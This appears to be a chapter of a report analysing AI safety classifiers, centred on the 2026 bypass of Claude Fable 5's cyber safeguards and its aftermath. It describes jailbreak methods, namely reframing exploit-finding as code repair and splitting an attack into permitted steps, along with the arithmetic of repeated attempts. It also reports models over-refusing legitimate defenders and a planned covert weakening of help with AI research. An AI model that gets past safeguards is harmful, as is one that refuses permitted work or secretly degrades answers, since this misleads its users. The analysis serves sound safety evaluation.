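Sharma and colleagues measured this effect for the version with the 0.38% rise. Of 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the average rise. The false positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU but 26.05% on the much harder ones from GPQA. A chemistry student would therefore seldom notice the classifiers, while a research chemist might run into them several times a day. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes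 at the same level of robustness. Cunningham and colleagues give no similar breakdown for the second version.

Anthropic also made all these measurements itself. Its employees wrote most of the first paper and all of the second, chose the test questions, designed the grading and counted the refusals in private traffic. They are fairly open about unwelcome results, including the 26% and the footnote about universal jailbreaks. They also thank government institutes in Britain and the United States for attacking versions of the system, but don't report what each institute found. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes a later post in which Anthropic recommends that developers document their safety tests well enough for others to reproduce them. Outsiders can repeat the attacks on Claude, but they can't recalculate a refusal rate without access to the traffic.

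A classifier also protects only the traffic it scores. During the prototype's test, a software error let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak. A much larger gap came to light in August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 11 months on exchanges with contractors. Those exchanges could not add to the refusal rate, and the classifiers could not have stopped a jailbreak in any of them.

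## The fix to Claude Fable 5 and its retest by a government institute

Anthropic also uses classifiers to keep people from getting Claude's help with cyberattacks. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past Claude Fable 5's classifiers, and a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic brought it back with a new classifier, which a government institute tested. The classifier seems to stop the reported technique nearly every time, but Anthropic has published no results for variants, and the model appears to have become much worse at one kind of ordinary debugging.

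### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend software. Fable 5 was open to everyone, and Anthropic relied on safeguards to keep the public from using its hacking abilities.

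Outsiders had attacked these safeguards before the release. SC Media reports that a public bounty programme drew about 100,000 attempts and produced no universal jailbreak, although two jailbreaks worked on particular simple tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute seems to have got further. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. Anthropic maintains that no tester found a universal jailbreak.

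Amazon's researchers then found that Fable 5 would reveal software flaws if they asked it to repair the code instead of to look for security problems. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received an export control order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

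On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the talks with "significant progress". Fortune (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Lutnick confirmed this on X. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

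### The dispute over how serious it was

The government treated the bypass as a serious failure. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence, and only of a narrow jailbreak.

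A senior official also told Fox Business that Anthropic's response to the government's concerns had led to the controls. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything, and said that in its first call the government gave no details and only asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. If the official is right, the controls were partly a reaction to how Anthropic behaved, so they are a poor measure of how dangerous the bypass was.

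Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with other models. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had identified for Amazon. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

This comparison shows that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but it doesn't show whether the technique would also work on harder ones. The researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted some. To find out how much the technique could unlock, someone would have to try it on code whose flaws only Fable 5 or Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe a test of this kind.

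The description of the code comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic had sent her Amazon's report for an opinion. She argues in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers didn't bypass a guardrail, because they had asked Fable 5 to help find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, which is routine work for defenders. They also needed several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report.

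About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reports that their main argument was that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good. But their support is little evidence of what Amazon's report contains, because Moussouris acknowledges that the colleagues who joined her hadn't read it.

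Kahn also points out a difficulty with her argument. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could make the same request to learn where the flaws are. A classifier that sees only the conversation often can't tell whether a company is sending in its own code for ordinary defensive work or somebody else is sending in that code, possibly to prepare for a break-in.

### The safety margin

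Fable 5 refused to examine the code but then did much the same work when the researchers described the task differently, so they had evidently got past some safeguard. Anthropic says they got into the safety margin, where the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless.

Cyber requests range from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with ambiguous ones in between. A classifier makes mistakes near its boundary, so if Anthropic put the boundary exactly where the ambiguous requests begin, some of them would get through. Anthropic therefore puts the boundary well inside the benign range, and for Fable 5 it made this margin much larger than for any earlier model.

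The margin also helps against jailbreaks. If a change of wording makes the classifier rate requests as somewhat safer than they are, a request in the safety margin will get through, but a request for a complete attack may still be rated dangerous enough to block. Anthropic calls a technique that only reaches the margin, or sometimes slightly beyond it, a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one specific harmful thing, and Anthropic considers universal jailbreaks the most serious.

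In a later post, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
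| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from false positives |

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained fits the low-risk or benign category, because other models could find the same flaws. The code demonstrating an exploit is harder to classify, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. It makes an exception for finding flaws that other models can find, but states none for exploits.

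A defender might use the demonstration to check that a repair works, and it probably gave attackers nothing new, since Haiku 4.5 could write it too. But by Anthropic's own list, the bypass seems to have gone beyond the margin at least once. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only the identification of minor, previously known flaws. The post of 30 June was the first to mention the demonstration.

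### What "over 99%" covers

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The post doesn't give the number of attempts, the code used in them or how far the requests differed from Amazon's. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier, Anthropic would need about 300 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident of a rate above 99%, and more if a few got through. It may well have run many thousands, but if they all repeated Amazon's requests, this would still be a replay test.

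A harder retest would change the wording or the programming language, spread the request over several messages, or make it a small part of a larger programming job. The most informative variant would keep Amazon's request but replace the code, which has flaws any model can find, with code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic may have tested some of these variants, since developers can generate them automatically when they train a classifier, but it has published no figures for any of them.

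Moussouris thinks any effective fix would make the model worse at repairing bugs and checking patches, because the prompts that worked were themselves defensive requests. Her argument applies to easy flaws, where attackers and defenders make the same request. It is weaker for the rare flaws that only the best models can find. For those, Anthropic could in principle check what the model is about to reveal rather than how the user asked, although a defender with such a flaw in her code would need the answer most.

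Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. An attacker who repeats Amazon's experiment may therefore get much the same information from the weaker model. The 99% figure counts only how often Fable 5 withholds an answer, so attackers may go without one less often than it suggests. The new classifier is useful against attackers mainly if it also stops them from using the technique to find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss, which the published figure doesn't measure.

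### The government's retest

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested the fix. CAISI had tested Anthropic's systems before. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how teams from CAISI and its British counterpart tested them at various stages of development. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that include testing before release.

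CAISI doesn't appear to have published a report on Fable 5. Anthropic describes the retest in one sentence, saying that CAISI's researchers tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". The sentence doesn't include the number of attempts, the success rates, a description of the attacks or the number of benign requests the new classifier blocked.

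The praise also covers the earlier safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had got past. If CAISI considers both versions extraordinarily strong, its verdict can't show that the new one fixed the problem. It does suggest that the government's testers rated the original safeguards more highly than the officials who imposed the controls did. That would be a disagreement within one department, and CAISI's figures would help settle it.

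Four days before the government lifted the controls, CNAS recommended a standing procedure in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce a reported attack "and its variants", try it on models from other developers, and only then judge how severe it is. This procedure would have produced most of the missing evidence. Anthropic has since promised to share new safeguards with the government after significant jailbreaks so that officials can test them independently, but has not promised that anyone will publish the results.

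After the redeployment, FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. This is good evidence that Fable 5 is relatively hard to jailbreak. But the test wasn't designed around Amazon's technique, and Fable 5's original safeguards might have passed it too.

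### A hundred tries at one per cent

If the classifier blocks exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, the formula used earlier for false alarms in long tasks). The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after about 300, which someone with a script could make in an afternoon.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. A classifier usually gives similar scores to similar requests, so it might block 99 wordings in 100 every time and miss the other one every time. An attacker who repeats one randomly chosen wording then has a 1% chance of succeeding, however often she tries. If she sends a new wording each time, her chance over 100 attempts goes back to about 63%.

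Attackers also learn from their failures. Fable 5 notifies users when it blocks a request. Honest users need this notice, but an attacker also learns from it immediately that she should try something else. But Anthropic can close an account after a suspicious series of blocks, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate jailbreaks. Under the independent model, an attacker who loses her account after ten attempts has about a 10% chance of success, unless she opens more accounts.

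A block rate is much easier to interpret if the developer also states how many attempts an attacker gets. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives this number with its safeguard results, for example the chance of a break within one attempt. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the lowest chance of a successful prompt injection in the tracker was 2.3% within 15 attacks, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If those attacks were independent, the chance would be about 0.16% for one attack and 14% for 100. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

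Amazon's technique is probably less dangerous than the 63% figure implies. Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help, and anyone who wants to find easy flaws can use another model without having to get past a classifier. The arithmetic would matter much more for a bypass that gave access to a capability only Fable 5 has.

### What the fix cost

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. The best public evidence comes from Mercor, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the company's June tests of Fable 5 with a rerun on the redeployed model.

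Mercor used two of its own benchmarks. APEX-SWE tests software work. Its Integration tasks mostly involve building things, while its Observability tasks require the model to diagnose faults from *telemetry*, the logs and other records that running software produces. APEX-Agents tests professional-services work. Each score is the share of tasks the model completes on a single try.

| Test | June release | After redeployment | Change in points |
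|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, Integration | 61.33% | 59.33% | −2.0 |
| APEX-SWE, Observability | 69.67% | 50.33% | −19.3 |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

Fable 5's overall APEX-SWE score fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, but it still ranked first, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 45.3%. Observability tasks account for about nine-tenths of the loss. Debugging and log analysis are on Anthropic's list of benign uses, so if the classifier caused the loss, almost all of it came from false positives.

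The fall in Observability is unlikely to be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 300 attempts in each part of APEX-SWE, with 209 successes in Observability in June and 151 after the redeployment. A drop of 58 successes is too large to be ordinary variation, even if Mercor tried 100 tasks three times each. The changes in Integration and APEX-Agents, however, could easily be noise.

The pattern is also consistent with the classifier being the cause. Amazon's researchers had asked the model to repair faulty code, and a classifier trained to catch such requests could easily mistake ordinary debugging for a search for security holes. Building new software looks less like such a search. If Anthropic had made the whole model worse, the APEX-Agents score would probably have fallen too.

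Still, a great many requests would have to fall back to Opus 4.8 to cause a drop of this size. If Opus 4.8 scores about 45% on Observability, as it does on APEX-SWE overall, the classifier would have had to hand it roughly four tasks in five:

69.67% − 0.8 × (69.67% − 45.3%) ≈ 50%

The share could be lower if Opus 4.8 is worse at these tasks than at the rest, or if changing models halfway through a task itself hurts performance. Mercor could check this by counting the fallbacks, but its post doesn't give that number.

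The comparison also does not exclude other causes. Anthropic may have changed something else about Fable 5 during the three weeks, and Mercor may have changed its set-up. Bhowmik's study of memory defences had a similar problem, where a change of model accounted for most of a loss that at first seemed to come from a defence. A controlled experiment would run the same model on the same tasks with the new classifier on and then off, which only Anthropic can do.

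Moussouris sees the outcome as confirming her prediction. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the organisations most in need of help will never qualify for access to Mythos 5, so they have to defend themselves with a model that repeatedly redirects their work to a weaker one. Attackers, meanwhile, can use foreign and open models. Anthropic's own tests support her point about attackers, since Kimi K2.7 could do everything Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. Mercor's results support her claim that routine work suffers, although they measure general debugging, not security work. Neither source measures whether any organisation has become easier to attack.

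### A scale for deciding how urgent a fix is

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since drafted a *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* scale. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Whoever rates a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

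- **Capability gain.** How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models?
- **Breadth.** How many different targets and kinds of attack does it work for?
- **Ease of weaponisation.** How little effort and skill does someone who knows the technique need to turn it into a working attack?
- **Discoverability.** How easily could an attacker find or obtain the technique? A published one gets the full score.

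If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. Raters may raise this level, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is possible soon, but they may not lower it. This prevents a developer from lowering a bad rating afterwards, but not from scoring the axes leniently.

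Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing from the model's help.

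By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do the same work, so Amazon's bypass would also get CJS-0. By the account in Fox Business, the bypass gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5, so it would score high for both capability gain and breadth. It took little skill with AI models, and since news reports have described it, it would now get the top score for discoverability. The scale therefore wouldn't have settled the argument in June, but it would have shown both parties that they disagreed mainly about capability gain. They could have tested that by trying the technique on harder flaws.

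Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. In the most severe cases, such as when attackers are already using a jailbreak to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It sets no deadlines for the lower levels. Engineers would have time after a low rating to look for variants and measure false positives before they ship a fix, which would ease the conflict between speed and thoroughness that Stone describes in ordinary software.

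The rating also bears on how much a fix may reasonably inconvenience benign users. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, even a modest rise in false positives is hard to justify on security grounds. By Anthropic's own reasoning, the case for the new classifier was weak unless it also blocks more dangerous uses of the technique. Anthropic had another reason to build it. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes the added guardrails as part of the company's agreement with the government.

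CNAS proposes rating jailbreaks on different axes: how universal the jailbreak is, how dangerous the unlocked material is, how widely available the technique is, and whether it works only in a single exchange or also in long agentic tasks. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for task length, although an agent that works for hours can do more damage than one bad answer. CNAS would also have government agencies do the rating. That would have been awkward in June, when the government and Anthropic were both parties to the dispute.

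According to Kumari in *Explained*, a later version of the idea came in November 2026 from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0, which scores four components, very similar to the earlier ones, from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood.

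The main change is how the scores combine. Anthropic's draft adds them up, so a well-known jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly can score as high as an obscure one that helps them a great deal. In the Forum's version, capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest, so being well known isn't enough to get a nearly useless jailbreak rated critical. The Forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

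Both frameworks compare a jailbreak with the other tools available at the time, so its rating can fall without any fix as other models catch up. The rating can also rise if a developer puts a more capable model behind the same classifiers, because a technique that once revealed only easy flaws may start to reveal hard ones. The developer would then have to rerun the technique and rate it again.

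## Legitimate users blocked by cyber and biology safeguards

Mercor used benchmark tasks to measure how Fable 5's safeguards affect legitimate users. Scale AI, another supplier of training data, had already studied requests for help from people under attack. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of US students defend live systems against professional hackers. All the requests came from defenders, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake. The models refused 291, or 12.2%.

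Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. These models date from 2024, and the study measured refusals learned in safety training, not blocks by separate classifiers like Fable 5's. Refusals were most common for system hardening (making a computer harder to break into), at 43.8%. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malicious software, 22.7% for assessing vulnerabilities and zero for analysing logs. The paper doesn't give the number of requests for each task, so the 43.8% could represent as few as seven refusals out of 16 requests.

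### How the study counted refusals

A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm unable to" or "could be misused for". The 12.2% therefore includes deflections and vague advice, and possibly some complete answers that came with a warning. Scale's own summary, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), overstates the result by describing the whole 12.2% as outright refusals.

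Three of the researchers also labelled 200 answers by hand. The program counted 50% of these as refusals and the people counted 35%, so Campbell and colleagues call their published rates upper bounds. That doesn't follow. The program and the people disagreed on 40 answers, so the program must have wrongly flagged 35 and missed five. It flagged half of this sample but only 12.2% of the full set, so the sample evidently contained far more refusals than usual. Applying the same error rates to the full set gives

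12.2% × 65% + 87.8% × 5% ≈ 12.3%

Missed refusals and answers wrongly counted as refusals almost cancel out, so the total may be about right. However, five missed refusals are too few for a precise estimate, and about a third of the answers counted as refusals probably weren't.

### Attack vocabulary and claims of permission

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained any of eleven words common in attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. These rates fit 36 refusals among 118 requests with such words and 255 among the other 2,272. About seven in eight refused requests therefore contained none of the words, so students who avoided them would still have run into most of the refusals. The requests weren't matched pairs, so those with the words may also have asked for riskier things.

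Campbell and colleagues then trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. One program, which used only whether a request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of permission, scored 0.572 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Another, which used the meaning of the whole request, scored 0.827. The researchers conclude that the models react to how closely a request resembles harmful ones in meaning. Defenders can't easily avoid this resemblance, because to remove an attacker's back door they have to ask how it works.

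Telling the model about the competition, or claiming to have permission, didn't help. The models refused 21.8% of requests with such a statement and 11.6% of those without. When the researchers removed the statements, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or about ten fewer refusals. Some of that drop may be chance, because the researchers describe rewriting only the refused requests, and a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time. The highest rate in the paper, 50% for requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim of permission, could be five refusals out of ten.

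Attackers can also claim to have permission, so a model has some reason to discount such claims. But discounting them could be a serious problem for automated defenders, whose standing instructions will usually include a claim of permission. A student can rephrase a refused request, but a security agent working overnight may just leave the computer exposed.

### Under 5% of sessions

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, the use of one model's answers to train a competing model. At launch, it reported that these classifiers sent requests to Opus 4.8 in less than 5% of sessions on average.

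Security professionals reported much worse experiences. Matt Suiche told TechCrunch, in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, that asking for secure code was enough to get the weaker model. Varin Khera of SECStrike.ai told SecurityWeek that in his company's tests, ordinary defensive terms such as "CVE", the standard label for a publicly known flaw, often triggered the fallback. The 5% covers all fallbacks, including those that stopped real attackers, though Khera took it to be a false positive rate.

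Both accounts can be true, because a low average can hide a high rate in a small group, as it did with the Constitutional Classifiers. Suppose security work makes up 4% of sessions and half of those fall back, biology makes up 1% and all of those fall back, and 1% of the remaining sessions fall back. The average is

4% × 50% + 1% × 100% + 95% × 1% = 3.95%

Anthropic could truthfully report a fallback rate under 5% even if a security engineer lost access to Fable 5 in half of their sessions. Anthropic published its figure on launch day, before the public had used the model much. Later figures may fall without any improvement in the classifier, because biologists who learn that Fable 5 won't help them may stop asking.

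An anonymous test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how unevenly the classifier blocked questions from different subjects. The tester gave Fable 5 fifteen multiple-choice exam questions from each of eight MMLU subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
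| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the tester picked, but 15 out of 15 is unlikely to be chance. The computer security result counts against Suiche's guess that the classifiers are triggered by keywords, at least in exam questions. They may respond mainly to code and practical tasks, which would fit both his experience and this test.

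The giraffe question was harmless, but the classifier may have worked as Anthropic intended. Anthropic had decided to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 for the time being, because well-resourced attackers might use Fable 5 for dangerous research and Anthropic had no narrower classifier ready. Better training reduces false positives where the classifier misjudges a request that the rules allow, but only a change of rules reduces those where the rules forbid a harmless request.

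### Safeguards that users couldn't see

Anthropic originally planned to limit one kind of work without telling users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the 319-page system card disclosed that Fable 5 would give weaker help with developing advanced AI models, such as building the systems used to train them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the card's description of the methods, which included altering the user's prompt and using *steering vectors*, numbers added to a model's internal activations to steer its behaviour.

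AI researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic gave in the next day. It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology do.

Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower range of requests, with "very few false positives". This is an advantage because notices help attackers, and a developer who sends them has to block nearby requests as well. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the visible version.

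But a hidden false positive does more damage than a visible one. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to code two training methods so she can compare them, and a safeguard secretly makes the code for one of them worse. She may publish the wrong conclusion. If she had been notified, she could have used another model. In terms of the threshold rule given earlier, secrecy reduces the number of wrongful blocks but greatly increases the harm from each one. It also prevents outsiders from counting them, so nobody could have run the MMLU test on this safeguard.

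Other critics objected to the restriction itself, so making the safeguard visible didn't resolve their complaints. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

### New rules for biology

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reported that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in the company's tests. Over several weeks, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution, which lists forbidden and allowed topics. The new version described harmless uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on it. Anthropic then used the constitution to produce new training data and retrained the classifier.

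Users could now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and doctors could get more help with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic defends the remaining blocks by pointing out that medical research and weapons research can involve the same steps. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from work on the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. Anthropic also argues that starting with very broad rules was better for users than withholding Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months. That is a good argument for the launch, since people outside biology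 got the model sooner, but it gets weaker the longer the broad rules last.

The 85% figure is also ambiguous. The August post applies it to all biology-related fallbacks, while Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If 600 of every 1,000 fallbacks had come from such requests, cutting those by 85% would remove 510, reducing the total by 51%. A research biologist asking more advanced questions might notice no difference.

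The August post gives no detection rates, so it is unclear how well the new classifier still catches dangerous requests. Anthropic checked that the classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful content and on research with both good and bad uses. Anthropic says it got better at telling dangerous requests from legitimate ones, but making it less sensitive would also have reduced fallbacks. Comparing detection rates on the same harmful requests before and after the change would show how much of the 85% reduction came from each.

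### New rules for cybersecurity

Anthropic published much more about the cyber classifier released with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Part of the reduction came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in *source code*, which programmers write, but not in *binaries*, the compiled form in which companies usually distribute software. Defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the binary. The distinction is rough, because anyone can read open-source code. Fable 5.1 still may not do penetration testing or write exploits.

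Elsewhere the same post calls the 60% a reduction in false positives, which isn't the same as a reduction in interventions. The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline, because the classifier Anthropic added after the June bypass had made false alarms more common. Suppose the classifiers intervened ten times per 100 sessions at launch and 20 times after that change. A 60% cut from 20 would leave eight, only a fifth below the launch rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) does say that the company expects significantly fewer false positives than at launch.

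To measure false positives, Anthropic took real cyber-related sessions with older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's. They blocked more than Opus 5's because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, which is more capable at hacking than Opus 5.

Anthropic and three outside organisations also checked whether the classifiers still stopped attackers:

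| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's set of harmful examples | Not stated | The classifiers reached the top of the scale |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | 400 calls per run, eight runs | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon |
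| Gray Swan's automated attacker, chat | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful answers to two dual-use questions |

The first result is the least informative, because a classifier may catch everything in a test whose examples are too easy to reveal a loss of sensitivity. The automated attacker is a better check because it can detect when the classifier blocks it, return to an earlier point and try something else. It was also used in the same way against both models, so the result is reasonable evidence that the looser rules didn't make it easier to get help with the attacks in the test.

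The Trajectory Labs result shows a limit of any rule that judges one request at a time. In ten sessions, the testers split an attack into requests that the rules allow, such as to write a repair, test it or explain a type of flaw. They never showed Fable 5.1 the target or told it the goal. Four sessions ended in a working exploit, but only after a weaker model had done the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well without Fable 5.1's help, though it doesn't report trying this. Blocking such requests would bring back the blocks on repairs and tests that defenders had complained about.

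### What a fallback saves

A fallback model helps wrongly blocked users more on some tasks than on others. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the MMLU test, so a student who fell back to it would lose almost nothing. On Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers intervened so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, so a security engineer working on such tasks gets almost no benefit from the newer model.

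A fallback also has to work in the program the customer is using. In the MMLU test, which ran through Claude Code, blocked questions produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. The tester warns that one such error can halt a larger job shared by several agents. In Anthropic's tests on OSWorld 2.0, where a model operates a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task in which a safeguard intervened.

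Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them comes close to the controlled experiment that Mercor's rerun lacked. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Fable 5.1's stricter safeguards apparently reduced the number of successful tasks by about one in twelve, even after any help from the fallback. That is a noticeable loss on a test of general programming, although Fable 5.1's score was still much higher than Fable 5's 42.0%.

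Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a similar comparison for the next pair of models on a test of scientific work. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap that could be due to chance. This test uses different tasks from the earlier one, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the safeguards improved.

### Verified access

The students in Scale's study could only type that they had permission. A verification programme lets a developer check a customer's permission outside the conversation and then relax the classifiers for that customer. This is safer than training a model to believe what users say about themselves. The system card reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of permission it can't verify, which helps attackers as well as honest defenders.

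Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began in April 2026 as a free scheme with one level of access to some Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes an expansion on 6 October to three levels of access, which now include Mythos 5.1. Anyone on a paid plan can apply. Members of Project Glasswing, the group of organisations that got the first Mythos model in April, move to the Specialized Access level, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic's separate Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, relaxes the biology safeguards for professionals and had enrolled its first participants by September.

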